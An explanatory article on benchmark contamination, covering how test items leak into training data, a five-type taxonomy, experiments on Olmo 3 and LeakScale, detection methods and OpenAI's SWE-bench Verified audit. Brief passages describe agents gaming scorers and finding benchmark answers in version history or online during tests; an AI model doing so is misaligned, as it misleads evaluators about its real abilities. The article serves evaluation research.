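# Benchmark contamination and open-ended evaluation tasks

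## What contamination is and what makes a task open-ended

Benchmark contamination occurs when an AI model has already seen a test's questions or answers, or finds them during the test, so that its score overstates its ability. A benchmark is a standard test that researchers run on many models to compare them. Large language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet, where researchers also publish most of their benchmarks. A high score can therefore mean that a model can solve the problems or that it remembers them, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone.

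Open-ended tasks are one proposed solution to contamination. An evaluator asks for something like a faster program or a tighter packing of shapes, rather than an answer that somebody has already written down. Separate software then measures how good the result is.

Researchers disagree on how broadly to define contamination. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) defines it as unintended overlap between training data and test data, which excludes cases where a model looks up the answers during the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) includes any information correlated with the answer that reaches the model "by a route other than the capability claimed". Under this broader definition, whether a test is contaminated depends on which capability it is claimed to measure. For example, a model's earlier exposure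 to a medical case report contaminates a test of whether it can reason its way to a diagnosis, but not a test of medical knowledge.

### How the questions get into training data

A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions with stored correct answers, which evaluators reuse for every model. MMLU, for example, holds thousands of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. A program puts each question to the model, compares the reply with the stored answer and reports the percentage right. HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, works the same way but stores small automatic checks and a reference solution for each problem. Publishing a benchmark openly lets anyone repeat the measurement, a benefit *LLM Olympiad* (2026) describes as transparency and reuse, but it also puts the answer key on the web.

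Benchmark questions posted online end up in web crawls, the bulk copies of the internet from which developers build training data. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for exact strings in very large text collections and used it to look for questions from 24 benchmarks. They counted a question as contaminated when at least 80% of its 50-character fragments appeared somewhere in the collection. By that count, DCLM-baseline, 17 terabytes of filtered web text, contained 27.7% of the MMLU questions they sampled. Across all the benchmarks, 82.6% of the contaminated items they found in DCLM-baseline had the correct answer beside the question, in the benchmark's own format. Copied benchmark files explain only part of the contamination. Some benchmark makers took their questions from the web, some online quizzes borrow from benchmarks, and blogs and papers quote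 an item or two as examples. New benchmarks also become contaminated over time. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was absent from the two older collections they searched, but 0.9% of it appeared in a crawl from early 2025 and 2.0% in the next one.

Benchmark problems can also enter training data through solution pages. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and write-ups that preserve a problem's structure even where they change its text. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for HumanEval's problems and found each one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Xu and colleagues found at most one HumanEval problem in any of their general web collections, so code repositories look like the more important source of contamination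 for this benchmark.

Testing a model can also leak the questions. An outsider who tests a commercial model has to send it the questions, and the company may then train on them if it uses samples of its users' traffic as training data, as Matton and colleagues point out. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by evaluating closed models through web interfaces. A developer may also train a new model on an older model's published replies, a practice called distillation, and the new model may inherit whatever the older one had memorised. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even access-restricted benchmarks can leak in this way.

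Synthetic data, meaning exercises and solutions that a model writes for use in training, is harder to check for contamination because the wording is new. Matton and colleagues compared HumanEval with evol-instruct, a popular synthetic set of about 110,000 programming prompts, and found many pairs that asked for the same thing in different words. Such an item, called a semantic duplicate, is worded differently from a test item but teaches how to solve it. When they added evol-instruct to the training of one of their company's models, its HumanEval score rose by 9%, while its score on a benchmark they had written from scratch did not change. They could not say whether HumanEval had leaked into evol-instruct or whether there are not that many short programming exercises to invent, but the distinction matters little when interpreting a HumanEval score.

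The usual defence is a filter that deletes training passages sharing long runs of words with a test. In code, renaming a variable is enough to evade it. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that paraphrases, solution fragments and discussion threads can remain after a developer has removed every original question. Some developers may include test items on purpose, but *Measuring what Matters* (2025) considers contamination likely even among those acting in good faith. It also describes a slower process with a similar effect, in which years of effort to improve on one popular benchmark favour the techniques that happen to suit it.

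### The arithmetic of a leak

Suppose that a model can truly solve 60% of a benchmark's questions, that a fifth of the questions have leaked, and that the model answers leaked questions correctly 95% of the time. Then:

reported score = 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 48% + 19% = 67%

The inflation is the leaked share multiplied by the difference between accuracy on leaked questions and true accuracy, here 0.2 × 35 = 7 points. Weaker models gain more from the same leak. A model with a true accuracy of 40% would report 51%, and one at 90% would report 91%. Rankings can also change, since an uncontaminated model with a true accuracy of 65% would rank below the contaminated one with a true accuracy of 60%.

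The calculation assumes that leaked questions are as hard as the others, and the 95% is a guess. Cheng and colleagues note, based on earlier experiments, that models do not always use what they have memorised, so the size of the effect needs to be measured.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tries to correct real models' scores for contamination. The researchers gave base models, which have been through only the first and largest stage of training, a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out further test questions in order, with their answers, and even reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. Over many runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then recalculated each model's score, marking every reproduced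 question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among four models.

That correction lowers scores too much. In the worked example it would give 48%, when the true score is 60%. It cut ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, or six problems out of 164, but those six were the only problems the model had not reproduced, and it solved all of them. On GSM8K, the corrected score of 17.2% comes from the fifth of the questions that the model did not recite. It answered about 86% of those correctly, compared with its reported score of 91.2%. Even that comparison may understate the leak, because a question can be in the training data without the model being able to recite it word for word. Recitation is very strong evidence that the test was in the training data, but much weaker evidence of how good the model would have been without it.

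### Five types of contamination

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by which remedy fails against it. In direct contamination, the kind described so far, the training data contains the test questions themselves, in any wording or language. ERNIE's recital of HumanEval is a clear example. Word-matching filters miss questions that have been rephrased. In one experiment that Angulo and colleagues cite, training on rephrased test items brought a fairly small model up to the level of GPT-4. A hidden test set works against direct contamination because its makers never publish the questions, so crawlers cannot copy them.

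Other things can go wrong even when a test set is hidden. For example, a clinical genomics benchmark might involve identifying the gene that causes a patient's disease, and its makers might keep the test set private.

The questions are based on published case reports that are available on the web. A model trained on those reports can retrieve the association between symptoms and gene without having seen the question. This is derivative contamination, and hiding the test doesn't prevent it because the answers were online before the test existed. The benchmark's makers would have to check where their material comes from, or write questions that no single source answers.

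Suppose they do check, and use only evidence from before the gene was discovered. The answer can still be in the model's training data if the discovery came before the training cut-off, the date after which no material entered that data. The question then tests recall of a known fact instead of inference from early evidence. Angulo and colleagues call this temporal contamination. Restricting the sources does not prevent it, because the answer comes from later material. The remedy is to ask only about matters still unresolved at the cut-off.

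Distributional contamination occurs when a question follows a very familiar pattern. Even a new question about an unresolved matter may do this, so writing new questions is not enough to prevent it. Mathematical word problems are the standard example. Models that do well on freshly written ones often fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports something similar for software. On 89 programming tasks with altered requirements or starting code, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Such a result does not establish which type of contamination is responsible, because a model that had memorised the originals would show the same drop, and the altered tasks may simply be harder. Distributional contamination also has the loosest boundary of any type, since practising on similar problems is a normal way to learn. Angulo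 and colleagues set no threshold for it. They ask evaluators to choose, before scoring, a set of changes to the tasks that leave the tested ability intact, and to report how much the score changes.

Acquired contamination happens during the test. It mostly concerns agents, which are models that work through many steps using tools, for example to run code. An agent works inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, instructions and limits. An agent asked to repair a program may find the finished repair in the project's version history, or it may search the web and find the benchmark and its answers. Precautions about training data can't prevent this, even if the questions were written that morning. Evaluators can clean the environment, cut the network connection and read the logs afterwards, but isolation can fail, as it did in one evaluation in July 2026.

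So a hidden test set prevents only direct contamination. It keeps the questions out of the training data, but the other four types can occur without the questions being there. Unlike the other types, acquired contamination is specific to a single run of a single model, so benchmark makers cannot rule it out in advance for every user. Angulo and colleagues therefore want the disclosure attached to each published score, and have designed a form for it.

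### The parts of an optimisation task

All of these leaks raise scores because a correct answer exists somewhere and the score depends on matching it. An open-ended task has no stored final answer, and better solutions may always exist. The most relevant kind here is the optimisation task, where a program scores each solution with a number, such as its running time. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a collection of such problems from computer science, sets three conditions for each problem: nobody knows how to compute the best solution across all cases, a program can check any proposed solution and give it a numerical score, and a generator supplied with the problem produces fresh cases of varying difficulty.

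In one example, the model writes a program that packs a given set of irregular blocks into the smallest possible grid. The score is the share of the grid that the blocks cover, and any overlap makes the packing invalid. A human expert's program reached 87% and GPT-5's reached 47%. Nobody knows the optimal packing, but valid packings can still be ranked by score.

The scorer is the program or person that turns a submission into a score. It is also a new point of weakness, because an agent may find a flaw in the scorer or the rules and raise its score without doing the intended work. This is score gaming, and it differs from contamination: the agent has learned nothing about the solution, it has only changed what the scorer makes of it. The baseline is the starting solution that the agent receives. The reference is a strong human solution for comparison. With these, scores in seconds, bytes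 or percentages fit on one scale:

gap closed = (agent's result − baseline's result) / (reference's result − baseline's result)

If the baseline program takes 100 seconds, the reference 60 and the agent's version 70, the agent has closed 30 of the 40 seconds between baseline and reference, so it scores 0.75. An agent whose version takes 50 seconds scores 1.25. The formula works whether high or low numbers are better, since the signs cancel.

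*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 26 long engineering tasks, uses the same fraction with two changes. It cuts the fraction off at 0 and 1, and it replaces the human reference with a "ceiling", an estimate of what is attainable. Some ceilings are exact answers, some are physical limits of the hardware, and two are targets that the task authors chose. Closing half the gap on one task is therefore not the same achievement as closing half the gap on another, and an average over many tasks is a rough figure. Small changes in score also move the fraction a lot when the reference is only slightly better than the baseline.

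An agent's score also depends on its budget, which is the time, tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), computing, attempts or money it may use. Extra time soon stops helping on a fixed question, but it can keep helping for hours on an optimisation task. Cole and colleagues ran six models at limits from 1/128 of the allowed time up to all of it, and every model scored higher with more time. GPT-6 Astra did better at the shorter limits, while Claude Fable 5.2 led at the full limit with 54.6% to Astra's 44.2%. Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also found in *FrontierCS 2* that the leading agent changes with the money allowed per run. When comparing agents with people, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts the cost of tokens, of computing for experiments and of human labour.

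### Nothing to memorise, except the method

Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, argue that the field should move from problems somebody has already solved to measurable problems that are still open. Their example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. A model that perfectly recalled everything published would get full marks on a static benchmark, but in the speedrun it would only tie the current record. Beating the record requires something the published entries do not contain. Generating new test cases adds further protection because, in a packing task for example, a memorised arrangement of one set of shapes is no use for the next set.

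Open-ended tasks can still be contaminated, because a model can memorise good methods even where it cannot memorise a final answer. To make a task for FrontierCS 2, Mang and colleagues take the code that accompanied a research paper, delete the part that implements the paper's contribution, and ask an agent to write a replacement that beats the original. They block network access so the agent cannot download the deleted code, but most of the reference solutions come from code that was already public, and a model may have read the paper and the code in training. Recall alone should not be quite enough, because the agent has to improve on the original. On one task, for instance, the new code must run in at most 96% of the original's time with almost no loss of quality. But an agent that remembers the original already has most of the solution. In OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues give every agent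 the same snapshot of the web to search, but they acknowledge that this does not control for what a model already knew.

Developers can also train models on the type of task a benchmark uses. *FrontierSmith* (2026) describes a system that turns ordinary programming problems into open-ended ones in bulk. Models trained on the results scored 5.24 points higher on FrontierCS than models trained on ordinary problems with fixed answers. The gain may reflect real skill or distributional contamination, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

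Open-ended tasks thus remove the answer key, but contamination remains at least partly possible through the derivative, distributional and acquired routes. How much this matters depends on the agent's score. An agent that closes 0.9 of the gap may have invented a good method or remembered most of the reference. If it scores above 1, memory of the reference cannot explain the whole result, but memory of a better method published after the reference still could.

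## How much exposure raises a score: the Olmo 3 corpus and LeakScale

To measure how much a leak inflates a score, researchers need two versions of a model that are identical except that only one was trained on the questions. Outside researchers rarely have such a pair, but they can make one by training an existing model further on leaked material. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched a real training corpus for semantic duplicates of test questions, then trained models on similar duplicates. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, taught models invented facts that they could not have learned anywhere else.

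### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the models' training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched a random 1% of the pretraining data, the general text that a model learns from first, and all the data from the later stages that teach it to follow instructions. They looked for duplicates of questions from four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (programming contest problems), MuSR (long murder mysteries) and ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles). They also counted a more general problem as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question.

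To find such items, they used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For each programming problem, they took up to 100 close matches from each of five training datasets and asked Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, whether each match was a duplicate. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked the flagged pairs.

Every MBPP exercise and 76% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues describe these figures as lower bounds, because they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and the judge missed some real duplicates. But the judge also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicates in a sample they labelled by hand. With as many as 500 candidates per problem, even a low error rate can produce a false match, and one is enough to count the problem as duplicated. The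 76% therefore depends heavily on how well the second check works. When only the closest match is counted, the figures are 90% for MBPP and 28% for CodeForces.

What should count as a duplicate is also debatable. One MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The search matched it with a training item about finding the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, these are the same problem. But the training item is also a standard exercise that many programming students meet. Pairs like this one, which share an algorithm but have different problem statements, made up 63% of the confirmed CodeForces duplicates and 43% of a sample from MBPP. Only 15% of the CodeForces pairs were close to word-for-word copies. The search therefore shows that the training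 data covers the method for most of the CodeForces problems, but not that three quarters of the test leaked in the ordinary sense.

### What the filters miss

Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt the decontamination filters that several developers have described and ran them on the confirmed pairs. The best single filter, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, looks for shared strings of 50 characters.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
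|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (shared 50-character strings) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (shared runs of 13 words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3, full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These rates probably understate how well the filters work on raw text, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data and the duplicates that remained were disproportionately ones that word matching misses. Still, the filters catch almost none of those remaining duplicates, and nearly every filtering method that developers have disclosed works by matching words. The exception is a semantic filter that Google's Gemini 2.5 report mentions but does not describe. Spiesberger and colleagues propose using small models to judge whether two problems are duplicates, and they trained two that agreed with Gemini's labels about 95% and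 97% of the time. A developer who used one strictly would have to discard many ordinary programming exercises along with the duplicates.

The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in Olmo 3's training data, including 70% or more of the puzzles with grids of 4×4 or larger. The copies were in the data for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for successful answers. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

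Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% before that stage to 32.9% after it. If the copies caused the whole increase, the model gained about 9 points on the leaked half of the test (4.5 / 0.495), far less than the 35 points in the earlier worked example. The leaked puzzles were mostly the larger ones, which may have been too hard for the model even after it had trained on them.

### Training on half a benchmark

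To measure the effect directly, Spiesberger and colleagues split three of the benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 (trained the finished model a little further) on duplicates of one half. Some runs used exact copies, and others used synthetic semantic duplicates, such as a new MuSR story generated from the same underlying clues. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the step-by-step solutions that Olmo 3 learned from. The researchers then tested each model on the original questions from both halves, and on a control benchmark from a supposedly related field to see whether any improvement carried over.

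The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after fine-tuning. The rows for semantic duplicates of MuSR and ZebraLogic each show one of several versions.

| Benchmark | Duplicates | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic (new story) | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 → 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
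| ZebraLogic | Semantic (paraphrase) | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP | Exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

On MuSR, training on duplicates of one half raised accuracy on the other half by about 20 points, while the control stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning the gain extends to other questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. If that is right, holding back some of a benchmark's questions is not enough to protect them, because a model can do well on the hidden questions by training on near-copies of the public ones.

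The effect varied a lot between benchmarks. Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, and the most heavily altered version lowered accuracy by almost 9 points on both halves. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because about half of the test was already in Olmo 3's training data, including many of the supposedly unseen questions.

The evidence that the gains are shallow is weaker than the evidence that they exist, because two of the three controls could hardly have detected a transfer. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, where random guessing gets about 24%. A model could become noticeably better at murder mysteries and still fail that test. ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles. Only HumanEval, the control for MBPP, was well placed to detect a transfer, since both test writing short Python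 functions. Its score rose by nearly 12 points after training on semantic duplicates.

It is also unclear how much of the MuSR gain comes from duplication. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that mere similarity cannot explain it, because fine-tuning on the closest non-duplicates in Olmo 3's data barely changed the score. But they had found nothing resembling MuSR in that data, so even the closest items were not very similar. They did not test a model trained on fresh murder mysteries that duplicate no test question. Such a model might well have gained just as much, given that a question's own duplicate helped no more than duplicates of other questions did. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the solutions, reaching 86–87% with Claude Opus 4.5 and about 82% with GPT-4.1 mini. These results look more like learning how to solve a type of puzzle than remembering particular answers, which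 would be distributional contamination under the five types of contamination.

### The effect at a more realistic dose

Training only on test duplicates is an extreme case, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to match the rate of duplicates in real training data. About 40% of the MBPP matches they sampled from the closest 0.1% of training items were semantic duplicates. This gives a rate of 0.4 × 0.001, or about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training items for each test question.

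They then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary instruction examples. In the contaminated runs, they replaced 500 of the examples with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, these were the scores on the 125 questions whose duplicates the models had not seen:

| Model | Clean training | With semantic duplicates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
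| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 points |

The Olmo result is the least convincing of these. After five passes there was no real difference between its two versions, and part of the later gap came from a fall in the clean version's score, from 57.4% to 51.0%. Both Qwen models already showed a difference by the fifth pass. Training on exact copies raised the Qwen models' scores to 99% or more on the seen questions, but their scores on the unseen questions were about the same as after training on semantic duplicates.

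The 10 to 11 points are probably too high an estimate for a typical benchmark. The rate comes from MBPP, where duplicates of the short exercises are unusually easy to find, and Spiesberger and colleagues applied it to MuSR, which had no natural duplicates at all. Because they duplicated 125 questions at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training data. A large pretraining run would also dilute the duplicates in far more unrelated text. But some developers now produce rephrased training data in bulk, so commercial models may have been trained on more duplicates than Olmo 3 was.

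Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that shallow gains may be enough for a developer who wants to cover every common task in training. Someone who needs short Python functions has no reason to object to a model trained on thousands of them. But the same score can mislead people who use it to predict how the model will do on unfamiliar problems.

### LeakScale: facts that a model cannot work out

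In the MuSR experiments, a model could raise its score by getting better at murder mysteries. Singh removed this ambiguity by writing questions that a model can't answer through skill. Each of LeakScale's 2,048 task families describes a small program with one value missing. For example, a program might list all records above a threshold, which the model has to choose from 3, 5, 7 and 9. The right choice depends on an arbitrary code attached to the task, and nothing in the task shows which value goes with which code. A model that has never seen this pairing can only guess, so it should score 25%.

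Half of the families use SQL, a language for querying databases, and half use Python. A scorer inserts the model's choice into the program, runs the program on hidden data and compares the output with the correct output. Before testing any models, Singh ran all four versions of every program. He kept only the families in which one version passed every check and each of the others failed at least a quarter of the checks.

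The experiment used two open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. For each model and language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that leave the original model unchanged. Adapter A learned the links for one half of the families and adapter B learned the links for the other half. Every family therefore has one adapter that has seen its answer and one that has not. For each model and language, the estimate is the average difference between them:

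effect = (1/N) × Σ (E_f − U_f)

Here N is the number of families, E_f is the accuracy on family f with the adapter that saw its link, and U_f is the accuracy with the other adapter. The formula compares each family with itself, so differences in difficulty between families do not matter. Both adapters also had the same amount of training on the same kinds of material, so any general effect of fine-tuning should largely cancel out.

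| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Effect (points) | After rewording | After renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

All the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, and since the models could not have worked out the answers, this is good evidence that the exposure itself raised the scores. But the models learned surprisingly little, given that each link appeared 64 times in training, in two formats that Singh repeated 32 times each. If a model either recalls a link or guesses at random, these effects correspond to recalling between 4% and 14% of the links.

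The size of the effect presumably also depends on the experiment's settings. Singh ran the adapters at 28% to 44% of their full strength and sampled much more randomly from Gemma on SQL than in the other three combinations. He fixed these settings before the main experiment, so he did not pick them to fit its results.

The last two columns of the table show the effect after Singh rephrased the tasks or renamed the tables and data fields. It persisted in every case, although renaming roughly halved it for Gemma on SQL. However, the code stayed the same in every version, so a model only had to recognise it and recall the value. The result shows that rewording a question offers little protection if a distinctive detail survives, but it is much weaker evidence about complete rewrites.

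LeakScale cannot show how much contamination inflates the scores of real models. Singh injected the facts after the models' main training and repeated them heavily, whereas a real test question may appear once or hundreds of times in a huge corpus. A model might also solve a real question without help, which leaves less room for a leak to raise its score. Each half also had only one adapter, so the confidence intervals do not cover the variation between training runs.

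The number of repetitions seems to matter a great deal. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained dozens of models from scratch with different numbers of copies of the test questions from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Scores rose with the number of copies, and larger models gained more from the same number. The rise was sharp at around 100 copies. HumanEval's problems have a median of 99 matches each on GitHub, so they might be in that range, although the threshold probably varies between tests and models.

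### Why outsiders cannot reliably test for contamination

These experiments worked because the researchers controlled the exposure. Outsiders cannot search the training data of a closed model, so they have to look for traces of it in the model's behaviour. A positive result can be convincing, as when a model recites a test in order, but a negative result is much harder to interpret. Angulo and colleagues describe detection as a floor because it can establish that there is a problem but cannot rule one out.

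Most methods use some form of membership inference, which means estimating whether a particular text was in the training data. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and it tends to give higher probabilities to text that it trained on. It also gives high probabilities to simple or conventional text, so it is difficult to tell which of these explains a high probability.

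In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 such methods on OLMo 2, an earlier open model whose training data they could check. They matched the seen and unseen texts as closely as they could on quality, date and vocabulary. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen seen text a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The best methods averaged only 0.68, although curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other material. When they deliberately mismatched the two sets of texts, the AUC of some methods changed by up to 0.42.

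That sensitivity helps explain why earlier results looked better. Many experiments compared texts from the training data with texts written after the training cut-off. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites earlier work in which a classifier could tell such sets apart without using the model. A high AUC in these experiments may therefore reflect differences between old and new text.

Pooling weak evidence from a whole benchmark works better than judging one question at a time, but benchmarks are often too small for it. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, derive an approximate formula for the smallest leak that a test can detect 80% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

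smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of questions tested, and e is the difference between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.68 corresponds to an e of about 0.66 if both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. For HumanEval's 164 problems, the formula gives a threshold of 29%. If a fifth of the problems had leaked, the test would miss the leak about half the time. With 1,000 questions, the threshold falls to about 12%.

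These figures are rough. The formula assumes well-matched examples of seen and unseen questions, which auditors of closed models seldom have. When Shihab and colleagues tested it, its recommended sample sizes were unreliable in all nine cases that met their validity checks. In a separate experiment, they found that paraphrased test questions left a weaker signal than exact copies, so the detectors, like the filters, are likely to miss semantic duplicates.

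Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods that pool evidence in this way. Across 25 models whose training data was at least partly known, the methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. That is not much better than guessing on what is mostly a yes-or-no question. Each method failed for its own reason:

- LLM Dataset Inference compares a model's behaviour on the suspect questions with its behaviour on similar questions that it has never seen. It wrongly reported that OLMo 2 had trained on the practice questions of two benchmarks, probably because those questions differed in style or difficulty from the ones used for comparison.
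- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates its own comparison text. A typical benchmark contains too little material to train a good generator, so the artificial text is easy to tell from the real text. With far more data, the method went from 12 correct answers out of 32 to 23.
- CoDeC checks whether showing a model other examples from the same dataset makes it less confident, which can be a sign of memorisation. It gave almost the same scores to the parts of a dataset that a model had trained on and the parts that it had not.

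Another approach is to look for questions that are probably clean rather than try to prove a leak. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, 2026) selects a single set of questions for several models while limiting the expected share that any of the models has seen. In a simulation with a 10% limit, the actual share was 3.8%. But the method requires a sample of comparable texts that every model is known to have trained on, which is hard to obtain with confidence for closed models.

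Most of these methods also need the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens, which commercial services often hide. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that uses only the model's output. The model is given a text to continue, with and without related examples in the prompt. The examples tend to help when the text is new and to interfere when the model has memorised it. On 11 open models, the test separated seen datasets from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.95. However, the unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so the age of the text may explain part of this result.

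The test did not work well on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, which made their results unusable. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that they had very likely trained on scored about the same as material from 2026. Lau and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models improve, because a model that already predicts nearly every word correctly leaves very little to measure. The test also requires writing the beginning of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow on their newer models.

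## SWE-bench Verified: public answers in training and during the test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each based on a real bug report or feature request and the code change that resolved it. From 2024, AI companies routinely quoted their models' scores on it. The models' training data included many of the answers, and some agents found answers on the test machine.

### How the tasks are built

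Users of open-source software report problems on GitHub in posts called issues. A developer submits a fix as a pull request, usually with new automatic tests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, turned issues and their fixes from 12 Python projects into tasks. The benchmark's makers kept only merged pull requests that changed the project's tests, according to the research group Epoch AI.

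The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The second set passes both before and after the fix, and checks that the change has not broken anything else. The changed code must pass every test in both sets.

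Some of the tasks were vague or unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task. It released the best 500 in August 2024 (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

The issues and fixes were on GitHub before the benchmark existed, and many developers train models on GitHub code, so this is mainly derivative contamination. Publishing the benchmark put another copy of each problem and its fix online.

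### Why OpenAI stopped using it

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: faulty tests lower scores, and models' recall of the fixes raises them.

The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the faults they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

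In 49 of these, the tests were too strict. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution that calls the function something else fails. In another 26, the tests check behaviour that the task does not describe. For example, one fix to the mathematics library SymPy resolved three issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

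The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tasks are likely to be more common among those. The 82 known faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, since a model would tend to pass those. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that SWE-bench's tests often accept changes that do not resolve the issue, so some faulty tests raise scores.

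OpenAI first noticed recall in its own model when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that is not requested in the issue. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

OpenAI looked for recall more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the task, the fix and the tests, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail the three models produced, and for the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

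All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks, though the published examples vary in how strongly they suggest memorisation. Gemini received only a task's identifier and wrote out the corrected rule for valid Django usernames, including the right line numbers, which is very hard to explain without memorisation. GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django should not query its database when the username is missing, which nearly gives the fix away, but it also reproduced a check for a missing password, which the hint did not mention. Claude quoted a comment and some code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. However, the fix had deleted these lines, so Claude may have memorised them from an older version of Astropy without seeing the fix.

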